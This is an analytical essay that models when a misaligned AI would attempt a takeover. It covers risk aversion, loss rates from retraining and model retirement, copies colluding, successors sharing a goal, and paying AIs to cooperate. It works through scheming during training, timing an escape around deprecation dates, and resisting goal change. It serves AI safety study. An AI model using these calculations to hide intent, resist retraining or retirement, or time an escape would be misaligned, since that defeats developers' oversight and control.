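The requirement of shared losses is probably the easiest to meet, because if one copy tries to escape and the developer finds out, the developer may withdraw every copy with the same weights. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes environmental variation, which changes birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which reduce a population at once. In its model, each has a separate term that affects which behaviour evolution favours. Withdrawing a model resembles a natural disaster more than environmental variation, because it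 removes many copies at once.

The number of generations is a bigger problem. Hintze and colleagues needed hundreds of generations to produce a moderate preference, and a line of AI models has had far fewer. Developers also change a lot between one model and the next, so an attitude to risk might not persist long enough for selection to act on it.

The way developers select models can even reward risk-taking. Suppose they train five steady models, which each score 1.5, and five variable models, which each independently score 3 or 0.5 with equal probability. If they keep only the best performer, they will keep a variable model 97% of the time. That figure would be the same if the bad score were zero, although both types would then have the same average.

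Developers also select models based on their behavior, so they would have no reason to remove one that was waiting for good odds before attempting a takeover. If the takeover succeeded, developers would no longer be able to select models.

Even if selection favoured long-run growth, it might not make every copy cautious. Suppose all copies that choose Gradual succeed or fail together, and so do all copies that choose Decisive, independently of the first group. With the numbers in the worked case, the lineage grows fastest if about 30% of its copies choose Decisive. It then typically grows by a factor of about 28 per round, compared with 13.7 if they all choose Gradual. This assumes that a failed Decisive attempt does no harm to the other copies. If one failure led the developer to withdraw every copy, the lineage would do much better with no Decisive attempts.

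### The many-copies argument for risk neutrality

Having many copies can also make an AI bolder if the copies all make the same choice but their outcomes are independent. A long series of gambles can have the same effect. Wilkinson (2022) uses this reasoning in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* to argue that evidential decision theory leads to risk neutrality in moral choices.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by what it should expect to happen if it learns that it has chosen that option. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. The agent's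 choice can't change what is in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because an agent that does so will almost certainly find $1 million in it.

In Wilkinson's argument, the universe contains many decision-makers similar to any given agent, and the agent's choice is evidence about theirs. If the agent cares about the total value of everyone's results, choosing a gamble is like choosing many repetitions of it. For example, an agent with square-root utility prefers saving one life for certain to a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. But it prefers the gamble if 1,000 agents make the same choice and their outcomes are independent. Wilkinson gives the same figure for an agent that follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², but that agent would need about 16,500.

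AI copies may not need evidential decision theory to reason this way. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that copies might all agree to act risk-neutrally, since each prefers the world in which they all do. Suppose each copy in the worked case holds 1 unit and cares about the total. Four copies with logarithmic utility are enough to make Decisive the better choice, by the same calculation as for an agent with four separate units. With a relative risk aversion of 2, within the usual human range, 22 copies are enough.

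This works only if copies care about what other copies gain. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers copies that range from valuing each other's resources as much as their own to not valuing them at all. A copy that cares only about its own resources has no reason to become bolder because others are gambling too. The cost of bargaining also depends on how much copies value each other's resources. Paying one copy ten cents a day is enough to keep them all cooperative if they care equally about each other's resources, but people must pay every copy if they don't care at all. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy as the safer policy.

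Wilkinson lists other cases in which the argument fails for a finite number of agents. There may be too few agents to overcome their risk aversion, or the two options may have exactly the same average. The argument also fails for agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), who resist long series of gambles too.

He thinks the argument succeeds if there are infinitely many similar agents, as several leading theories in cosmology imply. The total value is then infinite whichever option is chosen, so he compares the value inside a region around some starting point. One outcome is better than another if, for every starting point, its value within the region eventually becomes higher and stays higher as the region grows. The option with the higher average is then certain to produce the better outcome. Any theory that ranks an option higher when its outcome is certain to be better must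 therefore favor that option, even if the theory allows CARA.

An agent unsure whether infinitely many others exist can still resist if its utility has a ceiling, as CARA utility does. Wilkinson considers this attitude extreme because a possible finite gain can then outweigh a substantial chance of an infinite one. But an AI trained to value only its own wealth could ignore the distant agents.

For takeover attempts, the assumption of independent luck is the most doubtful part of the argument. Wilkinson allows for some correlation between outcomes, using a version of the law of large numbers that still holds if the correlation fades with distance, and he finds it plausible that it does. However, some uncertainties may be shared everywhere, such as how hard it is to make an AI's goals match its developers' intentions. Distant copies would not protect against being wrong about such a fact.

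Suppose developers' monitoring has a 50% chance of stopping every takeover attempt and a 50% chance of having a flaw that gives each attempt a 60% chance of success. Each copy's overall chance of success is still 30%, as in the worked case. But copies with logarithmic utility now choose Gradual however many of them there are, because monitoring stops every Decisive attempt half the time.

Copies on the same planet also compete for the same prize. If all the successful copies together can win only 1,000 units, extra copies make a success more likely but do not increase the prize. With logarithmic utility, four copies still choose Decisive, but 53 choose Gradual because their combined total under Gradual then averages more than 1,000 units.

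One copy's failed attempt could also expose the others. If four copies try independently, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is below 1%. Unless a successful copy could stop the developers from responding, all four would very probably lose everything.

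## Waiting and the risk of losing the chance to act

An AI has reason to wait if its chance of a successful takeover is growing, but its developers might retrain or replace it before it acts. The loss rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a waiting AI loses its opportunity in this or a similar way.

### When to stop waiting

Let p(t) be the agent's chance of success if it acts at time t. With a constant loss rate, the agent has a chance of e^(−ht) of still being able to act by then, so its overall chance of success is

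p(t) × e^(−ht)

This is highest when its derivative is zero, which gives

p′(t) / p(t) = h

The left side is the proportional rate at which the agent's odds improve. The agent should wait while that rate is above h and act when it falls to h.

Suppose the chance of success after t years is p(t) = 1 − 0.9e^(−0.5t). It starts at 10%, reaches 45% after one year and 67% after two, and then climbs slowly towards 100%. Under the rule, the agent acts when its chance reaches 0.5/(0.5 + h), or immediately if it starts above that.

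| Loss rate h | Chance of losing the opportunity within a year | Time the agent waits | Chance of success when it acts | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 6.3 years | 96% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4 years | 83% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.2 years | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.6 years | 33% | 18% |
| 4.5 or more | 99% or more | none | 10% | 10% |

This argument doesn't assume risk aversion. The agent either wins or it doesn't, so any agent that prefers winning will act when its overall chance of winning is highest, whatever the shape of its utility function. The size of the prize doesn't matter either, as long as it stays the same over time.

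Discounting also makes an agent act sooner. If success loses value at a rate of ρ per year, the agent maximises p(t) × e^(−(h+ρ)t), so the discount rate adds to the loss rate. Similarly, in forestry, a constant risk of fire affects the best age for felling trees in the same way as a higher interest rate. An agent with a loss rate of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9 acts after 0.6 years, as does an agent with a loss rate of 1 that doesn't discount, so an observer can't tell from the timing alone whether discounting or the risk of loss made an agent act early.

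*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also treats the risk of shutdown as extra discounting, but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about patience. At every step, the AI in this model collects a reward and faces a fixed chance of shutdown. It can end this risk by confronting people, which always succeeds but carries a one-off penalty. Its odds can't improve, so it confronts them immediately or never. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, an agent that discounts the future by 1% per step would accept a penalty of almost 49 steps' worth of reward. By the same formula, an agent that discounts by 10% wouldn't confront people even without a penalty, because it would miss one step's reward during the confrontation.

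Patience makes Saklakov's agents more willing to act and makes the agents in the table act later. These results are compatible because Saklakov models whether an attempt is worthwhile, while the table covers when to make it. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds. A patient AI whose position is improving probably has more reason both to attempt a takeover eventually and to put it off.

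### What determines the loss rate

The loss rates from independent dangers add up. If retraining, replacement and rivals each have a loss rate of 0.3, the total is 0.9, so an AI can have reason to act soon even though no single danger is urgent.

Retraining is a danger because it could change the AI's goal. To people, swapping one strange goal for another makes little difference, but *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that the AI would see it as a catastrophe. A common suggestion is that an AI can protect its goal by performing well in training, since its goal then no longer affects its score. The essay replies that if the goal doesn't affect the score, training also does nothing to preserve it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, similarly raises the possibility that such a goal might "float around" during training.

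An AI might tolerate a small change in its goals. The essay's author expects an AI to weigh its rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances of victory improve. If each year of training reduces the value of a later victory by a fixed proportion, that proportion acts like a discount rate and adds to h.

Rival AIs can take away an AI's opportunity to act or reduce its value. Carlsmith imagines an AI at a second-tier laboratory that foresees a general uprising of AIs in a few years. The AI could probably survive until then by behaving well, but by then many AIs with different values would be competing for power, and it might end up with nothing.

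Better safeguards, by contrast, leave the AI able to act but lower its chance of success, p(t). If they cut that chance by a constant proportion each year, they affect timing in the same way as an increase in h. If safeguards improve faster than the AI's own position, its chance of success falls over time, so it gains nothing by waiting, even when nobody is about to replace it.

Improving safeguards or replacing models quickly could provoke an early attempt, but that isn't necessarily an argument against doing either. In the example, raising the loss rate from 0.1 to 1 brings the attempt forward by nearly three years but also cuts the AI's overall chance of success from 59% to 18%.

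### How long models stay in service

Developers publish retirement dates for their models, which roughly show how quickly models are replaced. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI. The starting dates come from the models' version names and are close to their release dates.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
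| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 17 months |

These dates cover access for software developers, but a model's time as the main public product can be much shorter. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after release. A company can release a better model even sooner. The earliest possible retirement dates for Anthropic's five newest Opus models are about two months apart on average, which suggests similar gaps between their releases.

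If retirement came at random after 12 to 21 months on average, it would add about 0.6 to 1 per year to the loss rate. The AI in the example would then act within about a year, with a 33% to 47% chance of success.

Retirement isn't random, though, and an AI that knows its retirement date has more reason to wait. Suppose the AI is certain that its developer will retire it after 13 months, and it faces no other danger. It waits until just before the deadline and acts with a 48% chance of success. If retirement came at random, after 13 months on average, it would act after eight months with a 35% chance of success.

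A deadline can also make an agent act regardless of its odds of success. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) models someone who divides the time before a deadline between thinking and doing, and who is unsure whether doing will work. When the deadline is far off, she acts only if she is optimistic enough. In the final stretch, the "Hail Mary period", she acts whatever she believes. An AI would behave like this only if it had little left to lose, and it could lose more from a failed takeover attempt than she does from a failed project.

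The AI would also have to know when it will be retired. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI normally gives them at least six months for generally available models. A model that finished training before the announcement would learn about it only from a web search or its instructions. It could still expect to be in service only briefly, since its training data might include statements like Anthropic's that the company has historically deprecated most models around a year after release.

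Retirement may not be a total loss either. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and interviewing models about their retirement. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. An AI that believed this might treat retirement as a pause, although it would probably return to a world with stronger rivals and better safeguards.

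The larger problem with applying the waiting rule to a single model is that the model's odds of success may hardly improve. Once its weights are fixed, it can gain trust, tools and access, but most of the increase in ability goes to its successors. If it waits for AIs to become more capable, a successor may be the one that gets the better opportunity.

### Successors that share the goal

Carlsmith explores this with three hypothetical models he calls GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8. The developer's controls ensure that GPT-6 never escapes, but GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6's goal is to make a certain data structure. Behaving well might preserve that goal through GPT-6's training, but this helps only if GPT-8 ends up with the goal too.

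GPT-6 might try to pass on its goal by influencing the training of GPT-7, which would then have to do the same for GPT-8. Each would need the knowledge and opportunity to do so despite continual monitoring. Similar training might also produce similar goals without any effort from GPT-6. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be at least much closer to GPT-8's than to a given human's, though he adds that different training could make AIs' values diverge more than people are used to. He considers this one of the most worrying routes to scheming, which he defines as performing well in training in order to gain power later.

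AIs with different goals might instead make a deal, in which GPT-6 helps GPT-8 escape and GPT-8 later uses a share of its power to advance GPT-6's goal. But GPT-8 may not exist when GPT-6 has to decide, and it could refuse to keep its promise once it was free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding AI safety writer, has suggested that AIs could solve these problems by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith doubts that AIs only somewhat more capable than humans could do this reliably. He also considers AIs that value AI takeover for its own sake, whichever AI wins, but sees little reason to expect such a specific goal.

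The waiting rule can include successors. Let W be the chance that a successor wins, and s the value of its victory to the present AI, where 1 means as good as winning itself. If losing the opportunity hands it to the successor, the AI maximises

p(t) × e^(−ht) + sW × (1 − e^(−ht))

and acts when p′ = h(p − sW). At a loss rate of 1, the AI in the example waited 0.6 years. If a successor has an 80% chance of winning and its victory is worth half as much, the AI waits 1.6 years and acts with a 60% chance. If the successor's victory is worth as much as its own, it waits 3.8 years and acts with an 87% chance. This assumes that a failed attempt would alert the developers and end the successor's chances as well.

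A shared goal therefore has much the same effect as a low loss rate. Quick replacement would press an AI to act soon if it cared only about its own goal and expected its successors to have different ones. An AI that expected its successors to share its goal would have little reason to hurry, and would give fewer early warnings.

### What an AI gives up by delaying

An AI that waits may have to pass up smaller, earlier gains. In Carlsmith's account, an AI that isn't scheming can often pursue its goal directly during training and get a little of what it wants before it is corrected. Scheming makes sense only if the later gain is worth more than the early one.

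The payoff also has to arrive soon enough. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months and can't escape for at least a year. It has no reason to scheme to escape, however good its odds will be by then. An AI that doesn't care when its goal is achieved has no such limit. Carlsmith finds the arguments for expecting such goals fairly weak, but notes that rapid AI progress could make the opportunity come soon enough to matter to a less patient AI.

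Whether an AI waits also depends on how much it would gain from power. If an AI values every paperclip equally, and could make a dozen now or 10⁷⁰ after a takeover, it will wait even if a takeover is very unlikely. An AI that mainly wants at least one paperclip will make its dozen now. But if it can't make any during training, even this modest goal could lead it to scheme, because it gives up nothing by waiting. An AI also gives up little by waiting if training already rewards it for pursuing its other aims. Such an AI could do well at its job partly because it likes the work and partly because it hopes for power later.

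Some of these AIs would be content with escaping, or even with better opportunities in later training, and might never attempt a takeover. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained by the standard methods of 2023. That estimate covers whether a model would wait at all, and is little help in predicting how long it would wait.

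### Decades of patience or an early attempt

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI might wait a very long time to act because it doesn't age, so decades could mean little to it. While waiting, it could build trust and make people depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions, with little risk to itself. By the time it acted, people could offer little resistance. Yampolskiy still considers sudden takeovers plausible but thinks discussions of AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would wait.

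In the waiting rule's terms, this AI has a very low loss rate and odds of success that keep improving for decades. If the AI in the example improved its odds a tenth as fast and had a loss rate of 0.01, or about a 1% chance per year of losing the opportunity, it would wait 34 years and act with an 83% chance of success. That loss rate is far below what the retirement records suggest for any single model. Immortality doesn't lower the loss rate, because a perfectly preserved AI can still lose its access, its goal or its advantage over rivals.

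Dependence could lower the loss rate if people found the AI too useful to remove. There is some small-scale evidence of this. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month. The users' attachment delayed the removal by about half a year. Most users had meanwhile moved to a newer OpenAI model, so growing dependence on AI need not protect any particular AI. Yampolskiy's case is therefore more convincing for a line of AIs with a shared goal, or for an AI that people can no longer replace.

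*Can the AI afford to wait?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author thinks an AI could lose its chance to act through training or a change in the company's plans, so the first attempt to take power might come from a surprisingly weak system, perhaps one below human level at many tasks. People would be more likely to defeat such an attempt, and some defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might work. The author guesses that training is more likely to end the AI's chances than outside events, such as a company abandoning a project. But the AI can do less about outside events, so they limit how long it can wait to raise its odds of success by the last few percentage points.

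One commenter replied that an AI has options besides attacking and biding its time. It could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its values, and its arguments might outlast its deletion. The author agreed that a takeover is much less attractive when it isn't likely to succeed. Another commenter expected AIs with fixed, extreme goals to attack prematurely, mostly through overconfidence, but thought fixed goals unlikely. In this commenter's view, an AI without fixed goals wouldn't care enough about changes to its goal to rebel over them.

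A third objection was that the weakest AI capable of a takeover might not be very rational about timing, so some such systems might try too early and others wait too long. Someone else answered that by the time an AI has more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, its thinking will probably be quite rational. The objector agreed about its understanding of the world but doubted that it would be as rational in how it relates to its future selves. That doubt seems reasonable, because developers test models' knowledge of the world far more than how they would trade present goals against future ones. With many systems running, the first attempt will tend to come from one that overestimates its chance of success or the danger it faces, so early attempts are likely even if most AIs would do better to wait.

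An AI is also unlikely to know its own loss rate, and this uncertainty favours waiting longer. Suppose the AI in the example thinks its loss rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9. It would wait 3.3 years, almost as long as if it knew the rate was 0.1. An AI that knew its rate was 1, the average of the two, would wait only 0.6 years. If the rate is really 1.9, the uncertain AI's prospects are poor whatever it does, so it plans mainly for the case where the rate is 0.1 and waiting can improve its prospects.

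### When caution means acting sooner

The shape of the utility function starts to matter when timing affects both the agent's chance of winning and how much it could win. In both cases below, failure or replacement leaves the agent with 0.01 units.

In the first, the agent can act now for a 60% chance of 100 units or prepare for a year to win 1,000. Preparation raises its chance of success to 80%, but there is a 50% chance that a newer model will replace it first, which leaves a 40% chance overall. A risk-neutral agent waits, because waiting yields 400 units on average instead of 60. An agent with logarithmic utility acts now:

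Now: 0.6 × 4.605 + 0.4 × (−4.605) ≈ 0.92

In a year: 0.4 × 6.908 + 0.6 × (−4.605) ≈ 0.00

In the second case, the agent has a 30% chance of gaining 1,000 units if it acts now. Waiting a year would raise its overall chance of success to 60%, but rivals would take part of the prize in the meantime, leaving 400 units. The risk-neutral agent acts now because that yields 300 units on average, compared with 240 from waiting. The logarithmic agent waits because its expected log utility is 1.75 if it waits and −1.15 if it acts now. In both cases, the logarithmic agent chooses the option less likely to ruin it, which is acting early in the first case and waiting in the second.

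A threat to its position can lead a cautious agent to accept a gamble it would otherwise refuse. In the worked case, the logarithmic agent would rather keep its 1 unit than try Decisive. But if keeping the unit carries more than a 25% chance of falling to 0.01 units, the agent prefers Decisive, despite the 70% chance of failure. It would much prefer Gradual to either, so it becomes dangerous when its position is threatened and it has no safer way to improve it.

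*Investment, Consumption, and Hedging under Incomplete Markets* (Miao and Wang, 2007) finds a similar split among investors deciding when to make a business investment whose risks they can't fully insure against. If the investment pays a single lump sum, risk aversion leads them to invest sooner, because waiting exposes them to changes in the project's value. If it pays out over time, investing exposes them to the risk, so risk aversion can lead them to wait longer. A takeover that settled everything at once would resemble the lump sum, while one that left the AI defending its position for years would resemble the stream of payments. The comparison is loose, because the investor is certain to collect the lump sum and a takeover attempt can fail.

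## Takeover, cooperation and gradual accumulation compared

Several of the considerations so far favour patience or caution. Together they make up an argument that a capable AI would gather power gradually instead of staking everything on a takeover:

1. The AI values extra resources over a wide range, from what it has now to far more.
2. Its returns diminish over that range.
3. Accumulating gradually is less risky than attempting a takeover.
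4. Waiting costs the AI little.
5. Nothing cheaper than accumulating power would satisfy it.

Some AIs would not meet all of these conditions. An AI that wants only a hundred paperclips soon runs out of uses for resources. An AI with square-root utility has diminishing returns but still chooses Decisive, and an AI that expects to be replaced within a year can't wait without risking its chance to act. What people offer the AI and how much it trusts them largely determine whether the gradual path is safer and whether the AI would settle for less than power.

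### What makes a takeover attempt worthwhile

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, divides the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The AI must make plans, carry them out coherently and consider plans that involve a takeover. It must care about some outcome far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Its incentives must favour its best takeover plan over its best peaceful alternative.

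The incentives depend on the chance of success, p, and on four judgements by the AI. Satisfaction is how good it finds the peaceful alternative, and ambition is how much it values the world after a successful takeover. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. Carlsmith assumes that the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value, so it attempts a takeover if

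p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Carlsmith later illustrated this with an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values her ordinary life at 10, having the money but living on the run at 30, and capture at −20, and that her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 8. The theft then has an expected value of 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1, which is less than 10, so she stays at work. She would need a better than 71% chance of success to prefer the theft.

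Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover mostly leaves out this calculation because it assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route its inhibitions allow, so even slight ambition is enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. If the AI is already 99.9% sure, a takeover can add at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so a 1% chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt would deter it.

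Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not inevitable, that very fast progress would give a single superintelligent AI this kind of advantage. Slightly weaker AIs would exist by then and could help people restrain it. People would then depend on those AIs not to join it and not to seek power separately.

Gradual accumulation can count as either power-seeking or the peaceful alternative in Carlsmith's comparison. Honest earnings are part of the peaceful alternative and make it more satisfying, so an AI that can get much of what it wants honestly has less reason to try anything else. Secretly diverting computing power is a form of power-seeking, with its own chance of failure.

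### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* is to make satisfaction cheap to provide, by training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose utility function has a ceiling of 1. Suppose a takeover attempt has a probability s of success, and success would bring the AI almost to that ceiling. If it cooperates, it believes it will receive a payment x with probability p. A failed attempt or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. The AI cooperates if

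p × (1 − e^(−αx)) > s

which rearranges to e^(−αx) < (p − s)/p, and so to

x > (1/α) × ln[p / (p − s)]

In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI puts its chance of being paid at 51% and its chance of a successful takeover at 50%. The formula gives 100 × ln 51, so an offer of $394 is enough for the AI to prefer cooperation. The $394 is the present value of all future payments, or about ten cents a day if the AI discounts the future by 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want 98% of everything it could win in a takeover.

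| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | $11 | $106,000 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | no amount | no amount |

The price rises slowly as the gap between the two chances narrows. Halving the gap adds only about $69 when α is 0.01. Even the much less cautious AI in the last column would cost about $1,000 a day in the 51% case. Thornley and MacAskill consider this affordable because a day of its work would be worth far more.

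We can use the same reasoning to estimate how much an AI would want to be paid for a single task. Suppose a safety research task would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. If people needed five years to judge whether the work was good, and doing it well meant giving up any chance of a takeover, the second AI would want a promise of about $633.

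An objection to that last case, raised on LessWrong, is that an AI paid when people accept its safety plan has a reason to write one that pleases them, whether or not it works. Thornley replied that developers should pay a basic wage for good conduct whatever they think of the plan, and add a bonus if they later find that the work was good. This helps only if people can still judge the work by then.

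### When no payment is enough

If an AI's utility has a ceiling, an enormous prize tempts it no more than a large one, but the ceiling also limits how much it can value anything people offer for its cooperation. If the AI thinks people are 99% likely to keep their promise and a takeover is 99.5% likely to succeed, it will attempt the takeover even if they offer it the whole universe. Such offers therefore cannot restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win.

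Thornley and MacAskill accept this and rest their hopes on earlier, weaker AIs. Such an AI would know that an apparent opportunity might be a test and that it might be monitored. If it took the payment, it could reveal its unintended goals and do research that helped people align its more powerful successors.

The AI's choice then depends on p, its trust in the promise. Developers control nearly all the information an AI sees, and it will probably encounter many fake offers from users and researchers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs from training onwards, adopting public honesty policies, and possibly creating a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. They argue that promising small sums also helps build trust, because a capable AI will know that people can easily afford them.

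Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI that works for ten cents a day would be hard for outsiders to bribe if it trusted its developer more than them, because it would care far more about the credibility of an offer than its size. If it thinks its developer is 51% likely to keep a promise and an outsider at most 50% likely, it prefers $394 from the developer to an offer of the universe from the outsider. But if it thought the outsider was 60% likely to keep a promise, about $180 would be enough to outbid the developer.

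### Contentment and accumulation

Cooperation for a small wage is an easier alternative to gaining power, so the last premise of the argument for gradual accumulation does not hold for an AI that accepts it. Thornley and MacAskill add that such an AI would be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets, so it would find it almost impossible to grow its wealth and gradually take control.

Suppose the AI with α = 0.01 can stake any amount at even money with a 95% chance of winning. It would stake about $147 whether it had $1,000 or $1 billion, while a Kelly gambler would stake 90% of its wealth. The AI gains about $130 per bet on average, so its wealth grows linearly instead of compounding. "Almost impossible" is slightly too strong, because a million independent such bets would bring in about $130 million. Its wealth could also compound through safe investments, though at 3% a year $1,000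 would take about 700 years to become $1 trillion.

The AI is content only in the sense that it won't risk what it has. Thornley and MacAskill stress that diminishing returns don't imply diminishing effort, so it might work just as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its first if effort had no downside for it. It would also take more power if it could do so without giving anything up or taking any risk.

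An agent must therefore be moderately risk-averse to choose gradual accumulation. The table extends the worked case with a third option, in which the agent keeps its 1 unit for certain.

| Type of agent | Chooses Decisive | Chooses Gradual | Keeps its 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant relative risk aversion | γ below 0.73 | γ from 0.73 to 1.6 | γ above 1.6 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | α below 0.019 | α from 0.019 to 3.0 | α above 3.0 |

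The range for relative risk aversion is fairly narrow, and Toda's estimate for most people, between about 2 and 5, lies above it. The range for CARA looks much wider, but a CARA agent leaves it as it gets richer. Suppose an agent can repeat Gradual, multiplying its holdings by 20 with probability 0.95 and otherwise losing 99% of them. The CARA agent with α = 0.1 accepts twice, reaches 400 units if both attempts succeed, and then stops, whereas an agent with logarithmic utility always accepts again.

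That makes the logarithmic agent the better model of an AI that gathers power step by step, but its utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can still make it choose Decisive. In the worked case, about 280 million units was enough. An AI would be more reliably gradual if its utility kept rising across the gains that patient work could bring, then levelled off before the larger gains that only a takeover could bring. Some goals may have that shape, but a capable, goal-directed AI would not necessarily have such a goal.

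Extreme risk aversion can also lead an AI to commit petty crime. Thornley and MacAskill compare cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 with attempting a theft that has a 99% chance of yielding $10. Their example AI cooperates, but a more risk-averse AI, with α above about 0.07, would steal.

### Whether the gradual path is safer

Gradual accumulation is a safe route to power only if its cumulative risk is low. In the worked case, Gradual has a 5% total chance of failure. If that risk recurred every year, after 24 years the AI's chance of surviving would be below the 30% that Decisive offers.

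One critic of the proposal argues that, over a long enough period, a cautious AI might judge escape to be safer than depending on its developer. The developer might cut off the AI's income or delete it through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. That risk lasts as long as the AI depends on the developer, while an escape attempt risks detection only once. Another critic notes that other AIs may be reaching the same level of capability at about the same time, so waiting could also be dangerous.

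Thornley replies that a strongly risk-averse CARA agent behaves as if it were short-sighted. At any moment, the AI with α = 0.01 cares about gaining roughly the next $400 and very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day, it would earn that $400 in 40 days. If its yearly chance of losing everything were 5%, its chance of doing so within those 40 days would be about 0.6%. An escape attempt would probably put the $400 at much greater risk.

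This reply seems right for an AI that promptly spends its wages on its goal, since a developer can confiscate savings more easily than finished paperclips. It doesn't work for an agent that has logarithmic utility and plans over decades, which is the kind of agent most likely to accumulate power.

#### Takeover as a way to reduce variance

*Risk-Averse AIs* also considers whether a takeover could be the low-variance option. An AI that spends its wages on paperclips will slightly change where people are and when they meet, and so eventually which children are born. Those people will found different companies and buy different products, which could change the number of paperclips in the world by far more than the AI's own output. An AI that controlled the world would no longer depend on such accidents, which gives an AI that dislikes variance some reason to rebel.

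Thornley and MacAskill calculate how much. They take an AI with α = 0.01 per paperclip, the same chances of 51% and 50%, and a takeover that would yield 1,000 extra paperclips. Without any background variance, people must offer it enough to make 392.95 paperclips. They then add an independent random amount Y to the outcome of every branch except a successful takeover. Writing M for the average of e^(−αY), the AI cooperates if

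e^(−αx) < 0.01/0.51 + 0.5e^(−1,000α) / (0.51M)

More variance makes M larger, which shrinks the last term toward zero and raises the payment needed toward a limit of 393.18 paperclips. Removing any amount of variance is therefore worth at most 0.23 paperclips to this AI.

The effect is so small because a failed takeover leaves the AI exposed to the same accidents as cooperation. Variance therefore makes both cooperation and a failed takeover worse, and the takeover has a 50% chance of failing. The wage reduces the damage in slightly more cases than a takeover would. This result depends on payment being more likely than a successful takeover. If the AI is nearly certain to win, variance gives it one more reason to take over, though it would already prefer to.

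#### Takeover as protection from catastrophe

CARA utility is bounded above but not below. For an AI with α = 0.01 that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, compared with a maximum of 1. The AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI like this might seem bound to seize control to prevent such disasters.

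Suppose there is an independent 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and only a successful takeover can prevent it. Attempting a takeover leaves a 10% chance of the disaster. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 10.2 of those 20 percentage points the AI has its wage and can make 394 blue paperclips, which reduces the harm by about 98%. By the AI's own measure, cooperating is then equivalent to a 9.998% chance of the full disaster, just below the 10% from attempting a takeover, so it still cooperates. This result holds only if the AI can collect and spend its wages in the worlds where the disaster happens.

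Thornley and MacAskill admit that this sensitivity to disaster could lead a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare to try to drive humanity extinct, to rule out even worse futures. They therefore advise developers not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. An AI whose goal is to follow instructions and respect rules would instead regard serious disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid.

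### Objections to relying on risk aversion

An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe might eventually decide that this preference makes no sense. Thornley and MacAskill see nothing that would push it to abandon the preference, because a CARA agent isn't vulnerable to money pumps or moved by the arguments from long runs and many copies. Real AIs have limited computing power and can only approximate CARA, which may leave them open to some of these problems, but changing their preferences wouldn't remove that limit.

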